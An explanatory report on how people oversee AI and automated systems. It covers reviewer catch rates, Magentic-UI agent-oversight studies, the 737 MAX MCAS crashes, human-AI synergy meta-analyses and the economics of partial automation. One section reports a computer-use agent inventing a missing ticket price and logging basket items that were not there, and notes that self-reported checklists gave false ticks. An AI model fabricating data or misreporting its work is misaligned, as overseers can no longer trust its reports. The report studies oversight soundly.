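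Planting errors can keep reviewers alert and show how alert they are. Airports already do this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, proposes that any executive who relies on human review should mix known errors into the work, measure how many the reviewers catch, and set thresholds at which the machine must hand cases over. This is a consultant's proposal without results, but measuring the catch rate would give an organisation one of the two numbers in the break-even formula. With 100 planted errors, a measured catch rate of 40% would be accurate to within about 10 percentage points.

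The false-override rate, which is how often reviewers overturn correct recommendations, is harder to measure. To measure a rate of 3% to within half a percentage point, the agency would need about 4,500 files whose recommendations it knew to be correct. But an agency that measured only the catch rate could reward reviewers who overturn everything. Planted errors could even encourage unnecessary overrides, because people who expect more errors may also see more that aren't there. An agency can also plant only the kinds of error it has thought of, so this test leaves out unforeseen failures, which are the best reason for having a reviewer.

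Feedback did not seem to help people in Green and Chen's follow-up experiment. One group learned the true outcome after every prediction, which is more feedback than any judge or loan officer gets, and it was the only group that did not reliably do better than people working without the score. Supervisors of software may learn faster, because they can run the program and see what it does. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people overseeing a coding agent, participants supervised their agents better in the second round than in the first. But in 71 attempts, the task involved a defect that produced no error message, such as a faulty rule for refunds, and some participants missed the defect even after seeing output that revealed it. To succeed, participants also had to get the defect corrected and then check the new version.

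### Too much to check

People rely more on a machine's advice when they are under time pressure or the task is complex, according to earlier research reviewed by De-Arteaga and colleagues. AI agents make this worse, because one answer may depend on dozens of steps. Reviewers may also have little reason to check the machine's work if nobody rewards them for it.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how well people found the errors of a computer-use agent, a program that operates a web browser for its user, and whether a better display would help. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. Their agent, Magentic-UI, displays its plan, a description of each action and screenshots.

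In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once, as they might at work, and could step in at any time. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and made up an estimate. Three of those six participants noticed, but none of the three got the right answer. Another participant, who had asked for a pizza, read in the agent's log that it had put three items in the basket and believed it, although the basket held only two.

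Participants found the record of the agent's actions long, repetitive and hard to return to after doing something else. The researchers therefore tried three shorter displays on tasks the agent had already finished: a flowchart of its actions, a written summary with links to evidence, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants caught wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the summary and 65% with the checklist. The checklist was also the slowest, at about nine minutes per wrong answer. Each display was tested on different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but participants' explanations fit the ranking. Those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart shows a sensible sequence of steps without showing whether the agent carried out each one properly.

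For the third study, the researchers combined the checklist with the full record and linked each requirement to the relevant screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one, and half the answers were wrong.

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when they caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
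| Average confidence when they missed an error (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with each display. Accuracy rose slightly with the new display only because they rejected none of the 24 correct answers, whereas they had rejected two with the old one. The new display saved time and may have reduced such false alarms, but participants felt surer of themselves when they missed an error with it. With so few participants, the study could have failed to detect a modest improvement in catching errors.

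The researchers made the checklists by hand from the agent's own account of its work. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the display showed a green tick. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that these ticks contributed to the false confidence. A display built from the machine's account makes that account quicker to read, but it can't show what the machine left out. Several participants said they could check the facts the agent cited, but not whether it had overlooked a better source.

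The participants had advantages that a busy official would lack. They knew they were looking for errors, could redo the task in a browser, and spent nearly four minutes on each answer. At that pace, checking the benefits agency's 10,000 claims once would take about 650 hours. The agent in the third study ran on GPT-5, a model from 2025, and newer agents make fewer mistakes of this kind. That reduces the harm from missed errors, but it also means a reviewer needs a lower false-override rate for the review to improve decisions overall.

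### Missing information

Expert, alert and strongly motivated reviewers can still fail because nobody has told them what the machine does. Boeing fitted its 737 MAX airliner with software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated the nose was too high. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time. Boeing left the software out of the pilots' manual, and most pilots did not know it existed.

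On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 made the automated system MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. The captain countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The pilots could have stopped MCAS by cutting power to the motor that moves the tail surface, but to think of that, they had to recognise the problem as a fault in the motor's controls while several other warnings were going off. The alert for disagreement between the two sensors did not work on most aircraft of this model, including this one.

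A different crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft the evening before. They caught the machine's error, cut the power and landed safely. Their written report did not mention cutting the power, and the next crew did not learn of it.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) reports that safety assessments assumed pilots would react to such a fault within about four seconds. In 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. The design therefore relied on human intervention that Boeing had reason to doubt.

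After the first crash, Boeing told airlines how to respond, but this information alone did not prevent a second. On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 cut the electric power to the tail surface, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move it by hand, and 157 people died. Better pilot training would have been a weaker remedy than changing the software. When the aircraft returned to service, MCAS compared both sensors and could no longer push the nose down repeatedly.

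The call workers in Allegheny County were better placed to catch errors because they could look at the records behind the score, they had minutes rather than seconds, and nothing irreversible happened while they thought. An agency that wants its reviewers to catch errors can copy those conditions by giving them a telephone and the original documents, rather than a summary written by the system that made the recommendation.

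### Lack of authority

A reviewer who has found an error also needs permission to correct it. Allegheny County requires a supervisor's approval for some overrides. A rule like this takes up the reviewer's time and may suggest that the organisation expects reviewers to agree with the algorithm. Users of AI agents can face a milder version of this problem. When Magentic-UI asked for approval of an action, some participants wanted to propose an alternative but could only accept or reject the action.

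Removing these barriers doesn't necessarily improve decisions, because it also makes false overrides easier. A rule that discouraged overrides would probably have improved results for the managers in Hoffman, Kahn and Li's firms and for most of the judges Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied. But in Allegheny County, where workers had good information of their own, a stricter rule could have forced them to act on faulty scores.

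Requiring a supervisor to approve overrides helps if it stops more mistaken overrides than correct ones, which depends on what the supervisor looks at. A supervisor who sees only the score will tend to follow it. One who asks the worker what relevant information the machine lacks, and gets an answer that can be checked against something like a payslip or a doctor's letter, can approve overrides based on such facts and reject those based on hunches.

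## Do people and machines together outperform either alone?

Having people review a machine's recommendations is only one way to combine the two. The broader hope is that each will make up for the other's weaknesses, so that together they outperform either alone. The oldest way to attempt this is to give each the tasks it does better.

### Fitts's list

In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on designing future air traffic control systems. One chapter compared people with the machines of the day in 11 statements. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reproduces them in full. Later writers nicknamed such comparisons MABA-MABA lists.

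| People appeared better at | Machines appeared better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
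| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Taken literally, the list implies that designers should automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to people. Fitts and the other contributors were more cautious, and warned that nobody could foresee what machines engineers would build. Machines have since overtaken people at some of the listed tasks. For example, computers now store far more than any person can remember and recognise many patterns more reliably.

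In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, Dekker and Woods (2002) make the more basic criticism that a machine does not simply take over a person's task and leave everything else as it was. People adapt their skills and routines to the machine, so the strengths a designer relied on when dividing the work may not last. For example, an official who used to decide claims now has to watch for a machine's rare mistakes, a task people do badly. Dekker and Woods want designers to ask how people and machines can work together, instead of who should do what.

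The MABA-MABA trap that Crootof and colleagues describe is the lawmaker's version of this mistake. The person added to make up for the machine's weaknesses may slow it down and make its decisions less consistent, while the machine's speed leaves the person no time to consider the context. Their example is the USS John McCain, an American destroyer whose new navigation system was prone to errors. The captain therefore ran it in manual mode, without knowing that this removed some safeguards and let helmsmen transfer the steering to another station by accident. The display showed which station was steering, but in such small type that neither of two helmsmen noticed it was the wrong station. In August 2017 the ship hit another vessel and ten sailors died. The fault lay in how control passed between stations, which a list of what helmsmen and computers each do well would not have revealed.

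De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a theory of which tasks engineers end up automating, not as a design method. Read that way, its main claim holds up well, because engineers mostly automate tasks that machines can do with more precision, power or speed, or at a lower cost. But in defending the list this way, they concede much of what its critics say. Comparing strengths can suggest which tasks to automate, but only a test of the combined system can show whether the division of tasks works.

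### When a combination can win

Suppose a person and a machine answer the same questions. Let *a* be the share that only the person gets right, and *b* the share that only the machine gets right. Someone who always picked the right answer when either had it would beat the better of the two by the smaller of *a* and *b*. If the person is right only where the machine is too, *a* is zero and there is nothing to gain. Choosing between their answers can therefore improve on both only if each gets some questions right that the other gets wrong.

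Someone must also know whom to trust. If the person picks the right answer in a share *k* of the cases where exactly one side has it, the pair's accuracy is

(share both get right) + *k* × (*a* + *b*).

The combination is better than either side alone only if *k* is greater than the larger of *a* and *b*, divided by (*a* + *b*). When one side is usually the right one to follow, picking the right answer more than half the time is not enough.

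The bird pictures and fake hotel reviews in the 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate both conditions. People alone scored 81% on the bird pictures and 55% on the hotel reviews, while the machine alone scored 73% on both. The published averages don't show how often people and the machine were wrong on the same cases. If their errors were independent, the cases would divide as follows.

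| | Bird pictures | Fake reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 59% | 40% |
| Only the person right | 22% | 15% |
| Only the machine right | 14% | 33% |
| Both wrong | 5% | 12% |
| Accuracy with perfect choice between them | 95% | 88% |
| Accuracy the pairs achieved | 90% | 69% |

On these assumptions, when only the person or only the machine was right about a bird, people picked the right answer about 86% of the time. They needed 61% to outperform both people alone and the machine alone. With the reviews, they picked correctly about 60% of the time but needed 69%, which they could have reached by always following the machine.

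Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the machine at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. That would explain the different results for birds and reviews, but the experiment did not test it.

Assuming that people and machines make independent errors tends to overstate the benefit of combining them, because a case that is hard for one is often hard for the other. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured this overlap by giving 3,957 questions to AI models and people recruited online. The questions included whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe and whether a model was lying. The most common answer among three people was right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's model Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. If their errors had been independent, picking the right answer whenever either gave it would have produced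 87% accuracy. With their actual errors, it would have produced 78%, because the people were right and Sonnet was wrong on only 12.7% of all questions, instead of the expected 21.7%.

This still leaves a possible gain of almost 13 percentage points. People were also more useful to a model than a second model would have been. On the questions that Shi and colleagues set aside for testing, choosing perfectly between Sonnet's and Google's Gemini's answers would have given about 75% accuracy, compared with 78% to 79% for choosing perfectly between people's answers and either model's. That supports keeping people because they make different mistakes from models, even where they are no more accurate.

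But Shi and colleagues found no reliable way to achieve this gain. They tried automatic rules that chose between the two answers, mostly by comparing the confidence in each. They tested 260 combinations of data, model and confidence measure. Even with the rule that turned out best for each combination, the results averaged 0.3 points below the better single source.

Help from the AI did not solve the problem either. When people saw three possible answers from Sonnet with reasons, they were right on 21% of the questions that Sonnet alone got wrong, compared with 37% for people without help. On the questions Sonnet got right, they did 7 percentage points better than people without help. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, but their mistakes became more like the model's, which left less to gain from combining the two. The researchers caution that the comparison doesn't prove the help caused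 this. They had chosen tasks on which models still made many errors, so the possible gain from combining people and models may be smaller on other tasks.

### What the experiments show on average

To compare experiments that measure different things, such as accuracy, speed or the quality of a text, researchers convert each result to a common scale. Vaccaro and colleagues use Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two average scores by the standard deviation of individual scores. In its usual form,

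*g* = (average of the pairs − average of the comparison) ÷ (standard deviation) × [1 − 3 ÷ (4*N* − 9)],

where *N* is the total number of participants. The last factor corrects a tendency of small experiments to overstate differences. If 20 officials with a machine average 84%, 20 without it average 80%, and the standard deviation is 8 points, *g* is 0.49. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. A positive *g* means that the pair did better.

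The 2024 review drew 370 such effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. A follow-up from October 2026, also by Vaccaro and colleagues, covers only generative AI. It has 1,955 effects from 420 papers, but only 171 of them, from 54 experiments, include a score for the AI alone. The other effects cannot be used to tell whether adding a person improved on the AI's own performance.

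| | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Pair compared with people alone (augmentation) | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Pair compared with the better of the two (synergy) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| When the AI explained its answers | No detectable difference | More augmentation |
| When people and AI had separate subtasks | Too few experiments to tell | More augmentation and more synergy |

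The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. If the standard deviation were 10 percentage points, the 2024 figures would mean that pairs scored 6.4 points above people alone but 2.3 points below whichever of the person or machine did better alone. The second comparison slightly understates how well the pairs did, because the higher of two measured scores is more likely to have been raised by luck. The comparison with people alone may overstate their gain, since the smaller experiments in both reviews tended to report larger gains, which can happen when disappointing results go unpublished.

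Results also vary widely around the averages. In the 2024 review, people and machines together were more accurate than the better of the two alone in 140 of 315 comparisons on decision tasks, or 44%. Synergy is therefore fairly common, but one should not expect it by default.

Newer technology does not seem to have changed this. In the 2024 review, average synergy rose from −0.56 for experiments published in 2020 to +0.11 for those from early 2023, but the 2026 figure is negative again. The two reviews cover almost entirely different experiments, so this does not show a decline, but it doesn't support the idea that the problem was going away on its own. AI agents did most of the 2026 review, including finding the papers and extracting the numbers, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage. Errors in a few papers would probably not reverse the result, because synergy was still −0.20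 after the researchers removed eight experiments with unusual results.

### What makes a difference

Relative skill mattered most in the 2024 review. When people alone did better than the AI alone, the pair outperformed both, by an average *g* of 0.46. When the AI alone did better, the pair did worse than the AI by an average of 0.54. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, so when the AI was better, the weaker judge usually had the final say.

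The 2026 review reports that people gained more from AI when it was better than they were. The two findings are compatible because a strong machine can improve a person's decisions more, but the person also has more chances to make the machine's decisions worse. An organisation that measures only how much its staff improve could therefore rate the combination most highly in cases where the machine would do better alone.

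Synergy also varied by type of task in the 2024 meta-analysis. It averaged −0.27 on decision tasks, where people chose between options or gave a number, and +0.19 on creation tasks, where they produced open-ended work such as text or images. The difference was statistically significant, but the gain on creation tasks was not, because it rested on only 34 effects. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creating something usually includes routine work that AI can take over. Relative skill may also help explain the difference, since the 2026 review found that AI outperformed people by more on decisions than on creation. These findings do not show that creative work should be reserved for people.

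Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 review tested the kind of division of labour that Fitts's list suggests, with people and AI given separate subtasks in advance. In one, physiotherapists told an AI system which features of a patient mattered, and the system then made the assessment. It was right 93% of the time, compared with 75% for therapists alone and 87% for the system alone. In another, people edited an AI system's summaries of online posts. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, better than the system's own (4.7) but worse than those people wrote without it (5.8). In the third, the system classified some images and left the rest to a person, and the combination outperformed either alone. Average synergy across the three experiments was +0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87.

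The 2026 review found significantly more synergy where people and AI divided the work, but this analysis was exploratory, and Vaccaro and colleagues compared many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of comparisons. Someone who tests a dozen irrelevant features has a 46% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference if the tests are independent. Experiments that divide the work may also differ in other ways, such as using easier tasks. The 2026 review found more augmentation with divided work, whereas the 2024 review found less, though from only four effects. This evidence is too weak to settle the argument between Fitts's defenders and critics. To settle it, researchers would need to give the same task to the same kind of people, with and without a division of labour.

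Pooling studies can't make up for a shortage of experiments in a single profession. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found ten suitable studies of clinicians working with language models, published by June 2025. Only two had results on diagnostic accuracy or interpretation that could be combined. Clinicians with a model were 1.59 times as likely to be right as those without one, but the confidence interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74, so the estimate is almost uninformative. Two studies of combined scores for diagnosis and treatment showed a clearer gain of 4.9 percentage points, but the likely result of a new study still ranged from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. The models improved clinical documents, but factual error rates remained at about 26% to 36%. In studies that also tested the model alone, adding a clinician did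 not always help.

### Learning whom to trust

People can hardly learn when to trust a machine if they never find out whether they or the machine was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 review in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*. The typical experiment had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on the correct answers. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback.

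Average synergy was +0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it. Neither figure was clearly different from zero, and the evidence for a difference between them was weak. The evidence was stronger where the AI explained its answers, and synergy there was +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help once people have learned which ones go with right answers. Without feedback, explanations may just make wrong advice more persuasive. This could also be why the two reviews disagree about explanations, although nobody has tested that.

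No experiment in the set compared the same task with and without feedback, so the difference could have other causes. Feedback did not seem to help in Green and Chen's experiment with risk scores, perhaps because people can learn little from a single outcome about whether a 30% estimate was better than a 40% one. Berger and colleagues accept that people learn poorly when feedback is noisy or late, or when nothing in the case indicates who is right. Benefits officials may also learn that a refusal was wrong if the claimant appeals, but they seldom hear about wrongly refused claimants who give up.

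People and AI together outperformed either alone in a business game with quick feedback. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026), 69 participants in a classroom experiment managed the stock of a product. In each period they chose how much to order, then saw how much customers wanted. They lost sales if they ordered too little and paid for storage if they ordered too much. A standard formula recommended an order based on past demand. In some games, a language model first reviewed the formula's recommendation and gave its own, with reasons.

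| Who decided | Average profit score |
|---|---|
| The formula alone | 0.376 |
| A person advised by the formula | 0.466 |
| The language model, advised by the formula | 0.482 |
| A person advised by the language model | 0.534 |
| The language model, with a person's guidance every four periods | 0.464 |

People with the model's advice did about 10% better than the better of two benchmarks, the model alone and a person with only the formula. The formula was itself a machine aid, so nobody played unaided. When the person only gave the model occasional guidance, the results were no better than the model's alone.

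An average gain of this kind can arise even if no individual beats both the model and their own solo score. Weak players might copy the model while strong players ignore it, which would raise the average above both benchmarks. Each participant played a given game in only one way, so Baek and colleagues could not observe individual gains directly. Instead, they calculated the minimum share of people who must have gained. Suppose 70% of people would score 0.5 or less if each received the higher of their own score and the model's. If only 40% of those who work with the model score that low, at least 30% of people must do better with the model than either they or it would alone. In the three games, the minimum share was 60%, 30% and 36%.

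Others must have done worse by working with the model. Only one of the three games showed a clear average gain over the better of each person's own score and the model's.

The game met both conditions for a successful combination, because people and the language model overlooked different things and each period's sales gave people a quick check on the model's reasoning. In one version, some shipments never arrived, but the formula kept counting them as stock on its way. The model sometimes missed this, and people raised the orders. People also adjusted for sudden changes in demand and for seasonal demand for blazers. The model made the same kinds of correction to the formula, so these skills were not uniquely human.

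### Narrowing the person's options

Another approach avoids asking people to judge when the machine is right. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) let an AI system remove the options it rated worst and made people choose from the rest. The system scores every possible action from 0 to 1 and keeps those within a set distance of the best. With scores of 1, 0.9, 0.6 and 0 and a distance of 0.2, the person may choose either of the first two actions. A distance of 0 leaves only the machine's favourite, and a distance of 1 leaves everything. (The system also adds small random amounts to the scores, which helps its designers find the best distance with fewer trials.)

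In a test of this approach, 1,600 people played 16,000 rounds of a game about fighting a wildfire. The AI alone did far better than people alone, and in such cases pairs usually do worse than the AI. At the best setting, however, people with narrowed options did about 30% better than people without help and just over 2% better than the AI. They could not ignore good advice altogether, but they could still contribute when the system rated several actions as almost equally good.

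The drawback is that people can't correct the machine's worst mistakes. If the system has removed the right action, someone who knows a decisive fact, such as Professor Glotz's broken leg, can't act on it. The method also needs more than two options. If the benefits agency can only grant or refuse a claim, the system either leaves both choices open or makes the decision itself, which amounts to deferral. Finally, a 2% gain over the machine may not justify the time people spend producing it.

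### What laboratory averages leave out

Researchers can test for synergy only in experiments that measure people and AI separately. This excludes tasks that neither can do alone, where the case for combining them is strongest. Researchers also tend to pick tasks on which both people and AI make mistakes, since otherwise there would be little to study. An organisation therefore cannot use an average over these experiments to predict how well the combination will do on its own tasks.

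Participants in experiments may have less to contribute than staff would. Many were online workers new to the task, and in the 2026 review such workers gained less from AI than other people did. Berger and colleagues also cite the criticism that some experiments give participants too little information for even a perfectly rational person to find the right answer. Staff may be able to phone the claimant or look up the original record, as the call workers in Allegheny County did. But staff also face interruptions, targets and long days, so it is unclear whether experiments understate how well they would do.

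Most experiments also count all mistakes equally. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that it can make sense to keep a person who lowers average accuracy but prevents rare, very serious errors. If the agency's reviewers added 100 mistakes worth 1,000 euros each but prevented one failure worth 200,000 euros, the agency would save 100,000 euros overall, before paying the reviewers. An experiment with 30 cases per person would almost certainly miss that failure. A single session also can't show how staff change over months of working with a machine.

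An organisation can learn more by testing its own arrangement, if it also records how the machine performs alone. In the earlier example, officials using the agency's machine got 6% of claims wrong, and the machine alone got 5% wrong. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the agency would need about 8,000 claims with known correct answers under each arrangement, or fewer if it tested both on the same claims.

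## When is it cheaper to keep people for part of the work than to automate all of it?

Reviewers who correct few errors may still be worth keeping if full automation costs too much. A system that is right nine times out of ten can be cheap, while one that matches an experienced employee can cost many times more. The cheapest option may then be to buy the less accurate system and pay people to do the work it can't.

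*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) turns this argument into a model and applies it to visual tasks, such as inspecting luggage or reading scans. In the model, a firm chooses how accurate a system to build, which determines how much work is left for people.

### Why accuracy gets expensive

Part of a system's cost doesn't depend on its accuracy, because engineers have to build and maintain it either way. *Beyond AI Exposure*, a 2024 study by Svanberg, Li and colleagues from the same research group, gives the example of a small bakery that could use a camera to check its ingredients. These checks take up about 6% of a baker's work, so a bakery with five bakers earning 48,000 dollars each would save about 14,000 dollars a year. The study estimates that a system would cost 1.77 million dollars to build and 243,000 a year to maintain. A bakery would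 therefore need about 220 bakers to recover the engineering costs over five years.

The rest of the cost rises with accuracy, and it rises faster and faster. Researchers describe this with scaling laws, which relate the resources used in training a system to the errors that remain. To estimate one, Li and colleagues took an image-recognition model and trained it further on new kinds of object. They tried 80 combinations of model size, number of example pictures and number of categories, and fitted this formula to 4,000 measurements:

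*H* = *K* × (*α* ÷ *D*ᵃ + *β* ÷ *T*ᵇ + *σ* ÷ *M*ᶜ + *G*).

*H* measures how much uncertainty the system leaves about the right answer, *D* is the number of training pictures, *T* the number of training steps and *M* the size of the model. The other letters are constants that depend on the number of categories. Each resource is in a denominator, so each extra unit helps less than the one before. With two categories, *b* is about 0.4, so halving the part of *H* that depends on training steps takes 5.7 times as many steps and leaves the other parts unchanged.

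Li and colleagues compared a small system with a medium one, which had a model 20 times as large and was trained on four times as many pictures for five times as many steps. Training the medium system takes 100 times as much computation. With perfect accuracy as the goal, the estimated share of human time saved rose from 80% to 91% on a task with two categories, and from 35% to 75% on one with 500. The last improvements are therefore poor value on easy tasks, where a small system already saves most of the human time.

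### From accuracy to working time

A system that is right 90% of the time doesn't necessarily save 90% of people's time. To convert one into the other, Li and colleagues use entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. If the possible answers have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the entropy of the task is

*H*(task) = −(*p*₁ × log *p*₁ + *p*₂ × log *p*₂ + …).

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are to base 2. One bit is the uncertainty that one well-chosen yes-or-no question removes. Sorting a document into one of eight equally likely categories takes three such questions, so the entropy is 3 bits.

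A system's answer removes some of this uncertainty. The amount left, *H*(AI), is the average of −log *q*, where *q* is the probability the system gave to the category that turned out to be right. If it always gives the right category a probability of one half, 1 bit remains. People make mistakes too, so some uncertainty, *H*(required), remains even after a typical employee has finished. The share of human time that the system saves is

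*r* = [*H*(task) − *H*(AI)] ÷ [*H*(task) − *H*(required)],

up to a maximum of 1. This assumes that people's working time is proportional to the uncertainty they have to remove. Li and colleagues base the assumption on experiments from the 1950s, in which people's reaction times rose in a straight line with the entropy of the choice, and on later studies of reading and of simple decisions.

Let *W* be what the firm pays people to do the whole task, *d* the share of their time that a machine could in principle replace, and *A* the cost of the system. With the system, the task costs

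*W* × [*d* × (1 − *r*) + (1 − *d*)] + *A*.

The firm keeps improving the system as long as each improvement saves more in wages than it costs. If that stops being true before *r* reaches 1, partial automation is cheapest; otherwise, the firm automates all of *d*. If even the best system brings the total above *W*, the firm buys no system.

### Three systems for one agency

Suppose the benefits agency pays staff 350,000 euros a year to deal with incoming documents. They spend 80% of those paid hours sorting the documents into eight equally common categories, and the rest telephoning claimants about missing pages, which the machine can't do. Staff sort 98% of documents correctly. The agency can choose from three sorting systems. Each system assigns a probability to its top category and divides any remaining probability evenly among the other seven.

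| System's accuracy | Uncertainty left | Sorting time saved | Staff cost | System cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No system | 3 bits | 0% | €350,000 | €0 | €350,000 |
| 73% | 1.6 bits | 50% | €210,000 | €60,000 | €270,000 |
| 94% | 0.5 bits | 89% | €100,000 | €100,000 | €200,000 |
| 98% | 0.2 bits | 100% | €70,000 | €240,000 | €310,000 |

Raising accuracy from 73% to 94% costs 40,000 euros and saves 110,000 in wages. Raising it to 98% costs another 140,000 and saves only 30,000 more, so the agency should buy the 94% system and keep people for the remaining sorting. Full automation would still be cheaper than having no system, so an agency that considered only those two options would automate everything and spend 110,000 euros a year more than it had to.

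### What the model finds for the United States

Li and colleagues applied the model to the American economy using 420 tasks that rely on vision, from 263 occupations in a US government database. They surveyed 3,778 people familiar with these jobs, asking how often workers make mistakes and how often someone would be wrong if they had to guess, for instance while blindfolded. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to estimate how many separate judgements each task involves, how many categories each judgement has and how much of the task depends on sight, and five researchers checked the estimates.

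If every firm had to build its own systems, it would pay to automate work that accounts for 10.8% of the wages and benefits that go to this kind of work. As the cost argument predicts, most of this would be partial automation (8.4 percentage points) rather than full automation (2.4). For the other 89%, it is cheapest to have people do everything. More than 99.99% of firms would automate nothing, mostly because they are too small to recover the fixed cost of about $3.5 million over five years. For most of this work, then, people stay because any system would cost too much, not because the last few percentage points of accuracy are expensive.

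The figure of 3.5 million comes from a single IBM project, which forecast a series of numbers over time and did not involve images. Another input, the speed of a rented graphics chip, looks inconsistent. Li and colleagues list it as 4 trillion operations an hour, but Svanberg and colleagues, whom they cite, give 4 trillion a second. The training price that Li and colleagues publish matches neither speed. It is about 160 times the price that the faster speed implies for a system that makes a single kind of judgement. If their calculations used the published price, they overstate the cost of high accuracy and understate how often full automation is worthwhile.

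### Why the earlier estimate was higher

Svanberg and colleagues found that firms could profitably automate vision tasks that account for 23% of the pay for such work, a figure that Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* made better known. They considered only systems as accurate as the workers they would replace, and counted all the pay for a task if the system cost less than the workers. Li and colleagues allow the firm to choose a less accurate system, and they count only the working time it replaces.

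The newer method can lower the estimate of how much work is worth automating. In the agency's case, the older method would count all the sorting, because 310,000 euros is less than 350,000, while the newer one would count 89% of it. The newer method can also raise the estimate, because it includes tasks for which only a cheaper, less accurate system saves money.

Different cost assumptions probably explain more of the fall from 23% to 11%. Li and colleagues assume higher engineering costs, six rounds of retraining a year instead of one, and a thousand trial runs before the system is ready. They also assume that eight people label each training picture and that each judgement within a task has its own system. So the two figures don't show that automation became less attractive between 2024 and 2026.

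### One system for everyone

The agency's result assumes that it pays for the whole system itself. If five or more agencies with the same work shared one system and split the bill equally, full automation would become the cheapest choice. With five, each would pay 28,000 euros of the extra 140,000 for human-level accuracy and still save an extra 30,000.

The same thing happens in Li and colleagues' model. If one system served all the firms in an industry, it would pay to automate 96.7% of the relevant work. If one system served the whole economy, it would pay to automate 95.8% of the work fully and only 3.8% partially, or 99.6% in total. Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the best long-run outcome and not just a stage on the way to full automation, but their figures support this only where systems remain specific to one firm or the task is unusually complex.

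Even partial automation leaves people little of the visual work at this scale. Where industries would choose it, the system does 93% on average. Zoologists are an exception, because identifying animals can mean choosing between more than 250 species. The model automates about 6% of their working time, which is less than half of the time they spend on visual tasks, and it doesn't fully automate any of those tasks. Airport security screeners usually choose between ten categories or fewer, and the model automates nearly all of their visual tasks.

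Both occupations keep most of their other work. The screeners' visual tasks take up only 24% of their time, and across the US economy, vision systems would replace tasks that account for less than 4% of all pay, even if everyone shared the systems. A firm can therefore automate a task completely and still need the person who used to do it, because that person has other tasks. This is a stronger reason to expect people to keep their jobs than the cost of the last few percentage points of accuracy, but it doesn't give anyone a part in the automated decision.

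Svanberg and colleagues doubt that firms will soon share systems widely. A system that finds broken bones in X-rays may be no use for finding cancer in ultrasound images. Sellers also have to persuade many firms one by one, and firms may refuse to hand over their data. One manufacturer in their case studies wanted a system to recognise its own spare parts in customers' photographs, and an outside supplier is unlikely to have enough pictures of those parts.

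### Falling prices

Cheaper AI has the same effect as sharing. If the cost of the agency's systems fell by 22% a year, the rate Svanberg and colleagues assume for computing, full automation would become the cheapest choice after seven years. But the costs of labelling data and fitting the system into the organisation may fall more slowly, and they make up more of the total as computing gets cheaper.

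Price cuts also have less effect than one might expect when many firms are small. Svanberg and colleagues found that even with free data, free computing and a minimal engineering team, firms could profitably automate only 49% of vision work. In their simulations, the share would reach one half by 2026 if costs halved every year, but would still be below one half in 2042 if costs fell by 10% a year. Each equal increase in the share requires the same percentage fall in costs, because it extends automation to smaller firms or to tasks that take up less of a worker's day.

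These simulations assume that a firm has to adapt a system to its own task. This need matters less for language models. Li and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already sell theirs to everyone at a price per use, which is close to the case in which one system serves the whole economy. Svanberg and colleagues add that language skills carry over between settings better than visual ones do, and that firms often have plenty of text to train on, such as old emails and customer chats. A firm would still have to supply facts about its own products and rules.

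Li and colleagues expect their reasoning to apply to language models, because these also improve more slowly as spending rises, but they did not estimate figures for these models. If they are right, full automation would be more common for written work than for visual work, because a buyer using a general language model avoids most of the fixed cost. The cost of the last improvements would keep people in the work only where the general model falls short and a single buyer would have to pay to improve it.

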